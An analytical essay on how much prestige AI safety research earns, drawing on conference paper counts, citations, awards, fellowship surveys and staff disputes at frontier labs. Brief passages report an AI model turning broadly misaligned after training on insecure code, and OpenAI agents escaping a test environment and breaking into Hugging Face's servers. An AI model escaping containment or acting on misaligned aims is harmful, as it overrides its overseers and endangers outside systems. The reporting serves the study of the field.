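Machine-learning researchers earn their colleagues' respect mainly through accepted papers, citations and prizes. Students give up less by choosing safety research if it can earn them the same rewards. In 2019, safety research barely appeared at the three leading conferences, but by 2026 it made up about one in twelve papers at two of them. Safety papers also receive many citations, though few have won the field's top prizes.

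### The count of accepted papers

A classification released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers misalignment, in which a system acts on aims its makers did not intend, and the dangers of the most capable systems. The other three classes are general capabilities; ethics and fairness; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability.

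| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place in December. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so leaving it out probably changes the percentage little.

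The conferences accepted 5,630 more papers in 2025 than in 2023. Safety papers made up 643 of the increase, or about 11%, compared with 1.5% of all accepted papers in 2023. The other 89% included some papers on fairness or reliability, so it was not all capabilities research.

The conferences accepted 20% to 30% of submissions throughout, so the rise in safety papers mostly means more people were submitting them. The counts leave out rejected papers, so they don't show whether referees treat safety papers better or worse than others. ICLR publishes its rejections, so someone could run the same classifier on them and compare acceptance rates. If an accepted safety paper brings the career benefit that Miserocchi and colleagues measured for ICLR papers in general, students can now study safety and still improve their chances of a job at a top firm.

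### Which safety work the conferences accept

Four subjects make up 73% of the 2,328 safety papers. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Training methods for alignment are second with 457. Another 298 papers are about adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a system, and 286 are about red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

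Few papers cover the other subjects that safety researchers care about. Only nine in eight years were about control, which means limiting the harm a system could do even if its training had gone wrong. Five were about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. Three were about biological risks and two about the welfare of AI systems. Researchers may be sending such work elsewhere rather than having it rejected. A lot of safety research comes out in preprints, blog posts and workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for this December, and the classification covers none of their papers. Still, a student working on control has few examples of papers on the subject being accepted at a leading conference.

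The classification project also searched the full text of the safety papers for known safety organisations, programmes and funders, including the frontier labs. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 retrievable papers did, or 16%. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of the connections, which would raise the 2026 figure to only 17%. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy is credited in 120, and no other charitable funder is credited in more than ten.

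Most of the growth therefore came from people with no visible tie to the organisations that built the field. If they chose the subject because their colleagues now respect it, safety research is respected well beyond its founders. But they may have been doing much the same work before under another name.

### A broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), at Georgetown University, has measured safety research across a far larger body of work. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also put the share at 2%.

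ETO's definition of safety is much wider than the one used for the conference count. It covers any research focused on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on explainability, bias and the testing of systems in use, most of which the conference classification would put in other classes. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote mainly keyword-based rules to label many more, and trained a classifier on the results.

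The 2% and the 8.3% describe different years. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or just under 1%. ETO's share for that period is higher, partly because ETO counts more subjects as safety. But its total also includes a huge amount of applied work, such as programs that read medical scans, by researchers who have less reason to study safety, and this lowers its share.

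ETO updated its data in 2026 to cover 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO reports as 21% of the total, implying about 56,000 in all. Chinese authors contributed to 459,932 articles on AI of any kind, or 25%, implying about 1.8 million. Safety articles therefore now make up about 3% of AI articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles that apply AI to medicine.

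Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from improvements to ETO's database, but safety research has also grown faster than AI research overall in every country for which ETO lists both. The number of American safety articles rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all American AI articles. In China the figures were 365% and 119%. The growth in safety research may be overstated, because the classifier was trained partly using rules that could use an article's publication year.

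### Citations

Safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Safety research was growing faster, so its articles were probably newer on average and had less time to be cited, which makes the lead more impressive.

Safety articles get more citations than AI articles overall partly because of who writes them. Americans contribute to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, and their AI work gets more citations than average whatever the subject. Comparing articles within one country removes this effect. Safety articles still lead in all nine countries for which ETO lists citation figures for both groups, by between 11% in Britain and 94% in Japan. The lead is smaller than the worldwide figure of 75% in all of them except Japan. Safety articles from some large companies have no lead.

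| Authors from | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 |
| Nvidia | 61.2 | 102.7 |

IBM and Baidu resemble Microsoft, with slightly fewer citations for safety articles, while Tencent and Alibaba resemble Amazon. Company papers tend to get more citations, and a few introduce models or tools that thousands of other researchers use. These papers can raise a company's average citation count for AI as a whole far above its average for safety. A researcher at Meta or Nvidia who wanted citations would therefore have had some reason to prefer capabilities research, though a typical university researcher would not.

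These figures can't show how highly other researchers regard work on alignment or control, because ETO's definition of safety also covers many other topics. For example, it would include a popular method for explaining a medical program's decisions, which could add many citations. ETO's staff were also less likely to classify articles as safety research if they relied mainly on higher benchmark scores to make their case. If many of those are routine papers that few people cite, leaving them out would raise the average number of citations for safety research.

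### Awards

Between July 2024 and July 2026, seven of these conferences gave a total of 30 awards for best or outstanding papers. The count excludes runners-up, honourable mentions and ICML's separate prizes for position papers, which argue for an opinion.

| Conference | Top awards | Winners about safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 10 | A test of debate between language models |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 3 | PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences |
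| ICLR 2025 | 3 | A paper on the weakness of safety training |
| ICML 2025 | 6 | None |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4 | None |
| ICLR 2026 | 2 | None |
| ICML 2026 | 2 | None |

The first of the three winners listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Two language models with information that a judge lacked argued for different answers to a question. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% in a simple baseline without debate. When weaker language models judged, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

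PRISM contains conversations between language models and people from 75 countries, along with the participants' views of the answers. Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, present it as a resource for aligning models with people who disagree with one another, so it counts as safety research only under a fairly broad definition. ICLR (2025) announced the third winner, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The title refers to safety training that affects little beyond the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer.

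If the awards had matched safety's share of accepted papers in each year, about two of the 30 would have gone to safety papers. Safety papers won three, or two if PRISM is excluded. These numbers are too small to show that committees favour or neglect safety. None of the 14 top awards since April 2025 went to a safety paper, but that could easily be chance too. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) lists one safety paper, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, among five honourable mentions.

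ICML has awarded position-paper prizes to critics of how safety researchers set their priorities. One of the two winners listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners* (2025) argued that the field focuses too narrowly on harmful content and threats to human survival and should prioritize AI's effects on work. The 2026 winner argued that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. These prizes at least suggest that people outside safety research think it is important enough to argue about.

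The Matthew effect, in which well-known researchers get more recognition because they are already well known, could help them win paper awards at ICLR, whether they work on safety or other topics. ICML's 2026 award committee judged shortlisted papers without seeing who had written them, but ICLR's did not. One member of the ICLR committee proposed hiding the names, but *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this would have been hard to enforce because the conference had already announced the accepted papers.

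ICML also gives a prize each year to a paper from ten years earlier. The last three went to work on image recognition, faster training of neural networks and reinforcement learning. Safety papers have had little chance of winning, since even in 2019 the three conferences accepted only nine. Safety papers from 2024, when the number accepted jumped, will be eligible in 2034.

### Journals and international prizes

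Safety research has also reached journals that scientists in every field read. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on unrelated tasks, and its answers included malicious advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. ICML accepted the paper in 2025 but gave it no award.

In January 2026, Nature published a later version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). They compared the model trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not misbehave across unrelated tasks, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. Nature Asia reported that the same effect appeared in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that nobody yet knew how bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

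The most famous prizes have gone to capabilities research. In 2024, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for AlphaFold, and the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that led to today's neural networks. The Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for 2018, and to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, for 2024.

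This is partly because Hopfield and Hinton did their prizewinning work in the 1980s, when hardly anyone studied AI safety. But the Nobel for AlphaFold 2 came only four years after its success in the protein contest, where a public score showed how well it had done. Safety research has few such contests, and its successes often consist of preventing harm, which is hard to prove. Hinton and Bengio have used their fame from capabilities research to warn about the dangers of AI, which has given safety some prestige.

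### Urgency or relabelling

The number of safety papers more than tripled in 2024, over a year after ChatGPT's release. The delay fits the conference calendar. Authors submitted papers to ICLR 2023 before ChatGPT came out, so 2024 was the first year in which all three conferences could choose from work begun after its release.

Better models may have made safety research both more urgent and easier to do. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate as a way of supervising AI, but it could not be tested realistically until language models could argue a case. Betley and colleagues likewise needed a model that could write code and give advice. The number of conference papers on deception, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities also rose from almost zero.

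The growth in language-model research explains only part of the growth in safety papers. Between 2023 and 2025, language-model papers nearly quadrupled in Khanbayov and Kurban's count, while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than sevenfold. Language-model researchers were therefore probably choosing safety more often than before. They may have been responding, as Jacob Tsimerman seems to have done, to a danger that the new models made easier to see. That could happen even if safety research had no prestige.

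The rival explanation is that researchers have started to describe ordinary work as safety research. *Artificial Hivemind*, which NeurIPS (2025) named as one of its best papers, found that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Its abstract ends by mentioning "long-term AI safety risks", although the study is mainly about how varied the models' writing is. There is some basis for the link, since millions of people consulting similar models might come to think alike. But a few such words could change how a classifier labels a paper.

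Some methods also blur the boundary between capability and safety research. One of the best papers at ICML 2024 presents its way of sampling a language model's answers as useful for both. Semafor reported that the meaning of "AI safety" had widened to include problems such as bias as well as threats to human survival, a change that some people in the field praised and others criticised. That change should have had less effect on the conference count, which used the same criteria for every year and had a separate category for fairness.

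Relabelling should be easiest in subjects that are also useful for ordinary machine learning, such as interpretability, adversarial robustness and alignment training, which can make a product better at following instructions. Even if the classifier was wrong about every paper in these three subjects, and all 1,412 of them appeared in 2024 or later, the conferences would still have accepted 701 safety papers from 2024 to 2026, or 2.1% of the total. That is more than twice the share for 2019 to 2023 with no papers removed from that period. Relabelling in these subjects therefore can't explain the whole rise, even under this much too harsh assumption, but relabelling could still have inflated the numbers for red-teaming and other subjects.

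If authors are relabelling their work as "safety" research, they presumably expect referees, readers or funders to favour the label. That would mean the label has gained prestige, but the count of safety papers would overstate how much research effort has moved into safety.

The classifier used only titles and abstracts, which is where authors would relabel their work as safety research. A better test would be to have someone judge the experiments without reading the authors' account of why they matter. The classification also includes a score for how central safety was to each safety paper. If relabelling caused most of the growth, the average score should have fallen after 2023.

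## Where people trained in safety research go

Conferences now accept many more safety papers, but people who train in safety research can still go on to make AI more capable. Safety and capabilities research need similar skills, and a frontier lab can hire the same person for either. In surveys, most people who trained in safety say they have stayed in it, and very few say they have moved to capabilities research. However, many people did not answer, and those who answered classified their own work as safety or capabilities research.

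### The MATS surveys

The most detailed records come from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

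MATS also quoted three alumni who had put themselves in the capabilities category. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked on safety start-ups at a business incubator. According to an erratum, two of the three answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them would raise the capabilities share to three in 74, or 4%.

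Not all alumni outside alignment had joined a frontier lab. One was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Some planned to go into government, and one had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances.

MATS attracts people who already want to work on safety. In the summer of 2023 it paid participants $4,800 a month, and 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without pay. Like the biologists in Scott Stern's study, these alumni would have given up pay for work they valued. Alumni loyalty to the field is therefore partly a selection effect, and it is weak evidence of how a typical machine-learning student would choose between safety and capabilities.

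Later figures are similar. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded safety start-ups. By then it had trained 446 people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring in the field, says the 80% covers people who took part before 2025. It also warns that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows more successfully than other programmes.

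A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. The analysis that MATS published doesn't show how many alumni work on capabilities, because it doesn't separate lab employees who work on capabilities from those who work on safety. Its table of employers covers 106 people. The percentages work out to 101 people at safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be counted in both. The accompanying text gives a lower figure for safety organisations, between 50% and somewhat over 80% depending on the cohort.

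When alumni in the 2025 survey said how the MATS fellowship had helped their careers, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The fellowship therefore works partly as a signal of ability. Capabilities teams can use that signal as easily as safety teams, so training people in safety may also help frontier labs find good recruits for other work.

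### What the missing answers could change

People who have done well in AI safety are probably more willing to answer a survey from a safety fellowship than people who have left the field. Someone who now trains commercial models may find the questions awkward or have lost interest. MATS acknowledges that its 2025 survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

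Of the approximately 157 alumni covered by the 2024 survey, 56 said they worked in alignment, one said capabilities, and 85 did not answer in time. Two of those 85 later reported working on capabilities.

| Assumption about the 85 | All alumni in alignment | All alumni in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the two late respondents was in alignment | 89% | 2% |
| They resembled the people who answered | 78% | 1% |
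| They were half as likely to be in alignment and ten times as likely to be in capabilities | 57% | 8% |
| They were all in capabilities | 36% | 55% |

The answers alone are therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 55% of the fellowship's alumni working on capabilities. The top of that range is very unlikely, because people in a small field would probably have noticed if half the alumni had done so, but they could easily have missed a share of 8%, or about 13 people.

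The true share may be higher than 1.4%. One in 72 people who answered on time reported capabilities work, but so did at least two who answered late, and late respondents may resemble people who never reply more closely than prompt ones do. This is weak evidence, because MATS does not report how many others answered late.

Having people classify their own work adds a different kind of error. The person working on safety start-ups chose the capabilities category, although many people would call that safety work. The opposite mistake seems at least as likely, since someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions can reasonably call the job alignment even if the main result is a better product. Asking people where they work would not settle the matter either. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic for its safety mission and then worked mainly on making its models more capable.

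MATS could reduce the first problem by looking up alumni who did not reply, much as SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles to study the labs. But the profiles often wouldn't show what kind of work someone does, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use the title "member of technical staff" for people in very different jobs.

### The size of the field

Safety research could also shrink as a share of AI research without anyone leaving it, if capabilities research grows faster. The most widely used estimates put technical safety research at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025, counting part-time staff as fractions of a full-time job. Including policy, advocacy and other non-technical work brings the totals to about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

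The person who made these estimates listed every safety organisation they could find, then used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on safety. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. Anthropic has an estimated 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta five, together only about 15% of the technical total.

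Readers of the estimates found both overcounts and undercounts. The list includes one organisation twice and counts almost everyone at some research centres where only part of the staff study advanced AI. But it leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who don't call their work safety or who spend only part of their time on it. One reader thought the lab figures were too low and put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more. Another, based on the size of past corrections, suggested that the true technical total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

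The conference papers also suggest an undercount, because most safety papers accepted in 2026 had no visible tie to established safety organisations.

The number of technical safety FTEs grew from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year, although some of that growth comes from finding more organisations the second time. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. If both rates held for four years, the number of safety researchers per OpenAI employee would fall by three-quarters, even if nobody changed jobs. However, OpenAI's total includes salespeople, lawyers and its own safety staff. Zeki's figures cover only research and engineering staff, which avoids most of that problem, and they show OpenAI and Anthropic growing far faster than the safety field and Google DeepMind growing at about the same rate.

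Safety research has instead grown faster than the rest of machine learning when measured by conference papers. Both findings can be true if most of the new authors work at universities and companies that are not on the list of safety organisations. Relabelling ordinary research as safety would also increase the number of safety papers without adding safety researchers.

Plenty of people want to enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical safety fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the technical organisations it lists grew by another 26% that year, they would add only about 160 full-time jobs. Some fellows will return to their degrees, and others will find safety work at places the list omits. But the review reports that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise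 newcomers, so they tend to hire only juniors who can already work independently.

Many fellows will therefore fail to find a safety job, however committed they are. If one of them then joins a capabilities team, it could look as though the lab's prestige attracted them, even if they had no other offer in AI. Anyone studying these moves would need to know which safety jobs each person had applied for.

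### Safety staff inside the labs

Frontier labs decide how much time and influence their safety researchers' work gets. The best-known early conflict over this was at OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both left in May, and the company dissolved the team. Leike continued his safety research at Anthropic.

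Two months later, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. According to *top openai catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, his successor later left the team too, and OpenAI spread its work across several other groups. Mądry's reassignment is a clear case of a safety leader moving to capabilities research, but his employer made the decision, so it doesn't show what he found prestigious.

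In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for whistleblower protections. They argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Only 13 people signed, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Former OpenAI employees wrote that summer that the company had required people who resigned to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars.

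Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

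All three had built their careers in safety and continued to work on it when they joined OpenAI. Korbak wrote his doctoral thesis on aligning language models and then worked at Anthropic. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose chief executive says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

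OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. It also told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitments (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

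Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she clicked on a sensitive message by mistake, reported it within minutes.

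Balesni had been trying to persuade AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could check it for signs of bad behaviour. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also deny leaking a story about a new technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

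Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide between these accounts. The three researchers describe rules that were still changing while they worked, so the company and a researcher could sincerely disagree about whether the researcher had broken one. Safety researchers often need to share unfinished findings with outside experts, and whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may lead colleagues who don't know where the limits are to share less.

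The case does show that a good reputation among safety researchers offers limited job protection. The three had started an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning, which brought together people from several companies, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI development. Their reputations may have helped the letter get national news coverage, but all three still lost their jobs.

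### Whether success in capabilities research gives a say over safety

Researchers known for making AI more capable may have more influence, because companies find them harder to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives, criticise company policy in public and complicate negotiations with the US government. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

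That would be an indirect benefit of prestige. Employers would listen to these researchers for fear of losing them, so esteem would matter mainly because it brings other offers.

In the most visible example, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry and that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the pressure from staff. Brockman told employees the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). His remark suggests that the argument had become disruptive, but does not mean he had changed his mind.

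Employees also told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California requiring independent audits. OpenAI said its positions depend on how fast its technology is advancing. People close to the companies attributed the change to executives who now expect some regulation and would rather shape it than fight it. The researchers may have sped up a change that public opposition to AI was already forcing.

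Employees' influence has not reached every state. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in places including Massachusetts.

The largest collective effort was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories include leaders of capabilities research, such as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and safety researchers such as Leike. According to the three dismissed researchers, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

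*Pacing the Frontier* drew far more signatures than the 13 on the 2024 letter, but the two letters asked for different things. The whistleblowers in 2024 wanted their employers to give up some control over what staff could reveal. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to act and does not require any company to slow down. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording. Signing it was therefore much less of a challenge to management. Even so, some employees were cautious. In the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

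Senior researchers have warned about their own companies' pace but have not been able to change it much. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, promoting it as a large step towards AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Three days later Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had paused some of its model development after the attack on Hugging Face, but Altman said the incident itself forced the pause. That publicly embarrassing failure seems to have done more to slow the company than Pachocki's standing did.

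Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, also came from the capabilities side. He had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Several colleagues publicly endorsed his criticism while keeping their jobs, including Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Their support suggests that Anthropic's staff had considerable freedom to disagree in public. But by resigning, Coxon gave up whatever influence he had over how the company trained its models.

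Competition between companies limits what researchers who stay can achieve. As their own statement describes, each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, because its competitors would continue. Someone who persuaded one lab to pause might therefore delay that lab's next model by months but the most capable AI in the world by much less.

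## Proposals to raise the standing of safety work

Competition between companies also affects which research they reward. Many people in AI safety think the rewards favour capabilities research, and they have proposed several ways to correct this. They disagree about whether more prestige would attract good researchers to safety or mainly people who want the prestige.

### The incentives argument

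The argument is clearest for organisations. DeepMind and OpenAI started with missions to build safe AI for everyone's benefit, and both later focused on capabilities. Proponents say they know of no company that has shifted from capabilities to safety. Investors expect a return, and safety research earns one only when it improves a product. A company that spent its money on safety alone would soon fall behind its competitors.

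In 2023, one version of the argument compared a total of about $10 billion available for alignment research with the $50 billion that companies and investors planned to put into AI that year. Spending on AI has since grown a great deal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Most of this money pays for products, which also depend on some alignment research, such as training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People who make the incentives argument accept this, but they expect most of the money to go to capabilities because the next product will need a stronger model.

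Researchers can earn recognition for either capabilities or safety work. It is easier to tell who deserves it in capabilities research, because anyone can test whether a system has a new ability, but nobody can yet test whether a method will keep a much more capable system safe. A safety researcher who wants esteem therefore has a reason to do whatever looks useful to colleagues. Since the two kinds of research overlap, people may also convince themselves that their capabilities work is safety work.

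The 2023 version also estimates whether saving lives, including one's own, is enough to make up for lower pay. Studies of how much people will pay to avoid small risks suggest that a typical person values their own life at about $6.5 million. A researcher with a 5% chance of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points would therefore gain a benefit worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250. She would give up $440,000 over five years if she took a $35,000 doctoral stipend instead of a $123,000 software job.

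| Whose lives she counts | Value of her safety research |
|---|---|
| Her own, at $6.5 million | $16,250 |
| Her own, at five times that value | $81,250 |
| 150 other people's, each at a tenth of $6.5 million | $243,750 |
| The same 150 people's, at five times that value | About $1.2 million |
| All 8 billion people's, at $20 million each | $400 trillion |

On these assumptions, she should choose safety if she cares enough about other people. But few researchers have a 1 in 20 chance of reducing the risk by that much. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, every figure in the table is 500 times smaller, and the benefit to her own life is worth only $32.50.

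The pay comparison is also between a doctorate and a software job, because no figures comparing safety and capabilities salaries were available. Better evidence would come from a frontier lab offering the same person posts on both its safety and capabilities teams. The lab's fame would be the same for both posts, so the difference in pay would show whether safety researchers accept less. Funders could also vary the size of grants at random among similar applicants and count how many left capabilities jobs. The argument includes no evidence from such tests.

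### Recruiting capabilities researchers

One plan is to recruit capabilities researchers into safety until someone solves alignment. Its supporters compare capabilities research to burning fossil fuels, which benefits the people who do it and endangers everyone else. Oil companies pay well, but working for one brings little prestige. If researchers saw capabilities jobs the same way, some might choose safety without a large pay rise. Supporters would try to raise the prestige of safety work relative to capabilities work through fellowships, retreats and conferences that feature admired experts. They would also talk to capabilities researchers one at a time.

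Critics of the plan think it is far too ambitious. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2019, and including engineers would raise the number of people to persuade to hundreds of thousands. Some prominent researchers have already spent dozens of hours on arguments about AI risk without being convinced. The safety field also has too few mentors for a large number of newcomers, and an organised campaign to change researchers' minds could offend them.

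It may not matter much whether safety recruits come from capabilities research. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 100,000 on capabilities, and each doubling of a field's workforce brings one unit of progress. If 1,000 people switch from capabilities to safety, safety gains one unit and capabilities loses only about 0.014. Almost all the benefit comes from the added safety researchers, so it would make more sense to recruit whoever is easiest to persuade, such as students.

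A supporter replied that fewer than 1,000 people make most of the progress in general capabilities. If 100 of 1,000 such people moved to safety, capabilities would lose about 0.15 units and safety would gain about 0.14. Slowing capabilities would then matter about as much as adding safety researchers, if the companies could not replace the people they lost.

One critic also suggested preparing to approach researchers after an impressive capability result or a serious accident, when they might be more receptive. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI's safety team fits this idea, although he was already worried about AI before its recent successes in mathematics.

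Another objection is that prestige attracts people who imitate good research. Newcomers who care mainly about status may not understand the problem, and may push the field to reward whatever they already do well. Proponents of this objection are happy for useful work to earn status among safety researchers, but they worry more about fame and money from outside. They point out that it is harder to get the public to admire serious attempts at alignment than to stretch the word "safety" to cover work that people already admire, such as preventing crashes in self-driving cars.

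On the other hand, AI research as a whole became very prestigious in the 2010s and still progressed faster, though it also attracted hype and dubious start-ups. But capabilities researchers could tell whether work was good by running the system. One defender of outside rewards thinks alignment research is also easy to check, and easier to check than a builder's work on a house. That may be true of a mathematical proof, but it is less convincing for an experiment whose value depends on how future systems behave.

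A prize could test whether prestige draws researchers to safety work and whether the newcomers do good work. Judges would list equally promising safety topics and choose the winners at random. Researchers would later count how many newcomers each topic gained, and experts who did not know which topics had won would rate the newcomers' papers. In Jin and colleagues' study of scientific prizes, the winning topics might have grown even without the prizes. Choosing winners at random would remove that doubt.

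The closest thing to an experiment is *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, which measured how persuasive 28 to 30 machine-learning researchers found each of several texts. The results can help someone choose what to send a sceptical colleague, but researchers who find a text convincing may still not change jobs.

### Academic papers and forum posts

Safety researchers also disagree about whose recognition to seek. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, modern alignment research grew largely from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside the university system. Until recently, most academics considered the subject very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

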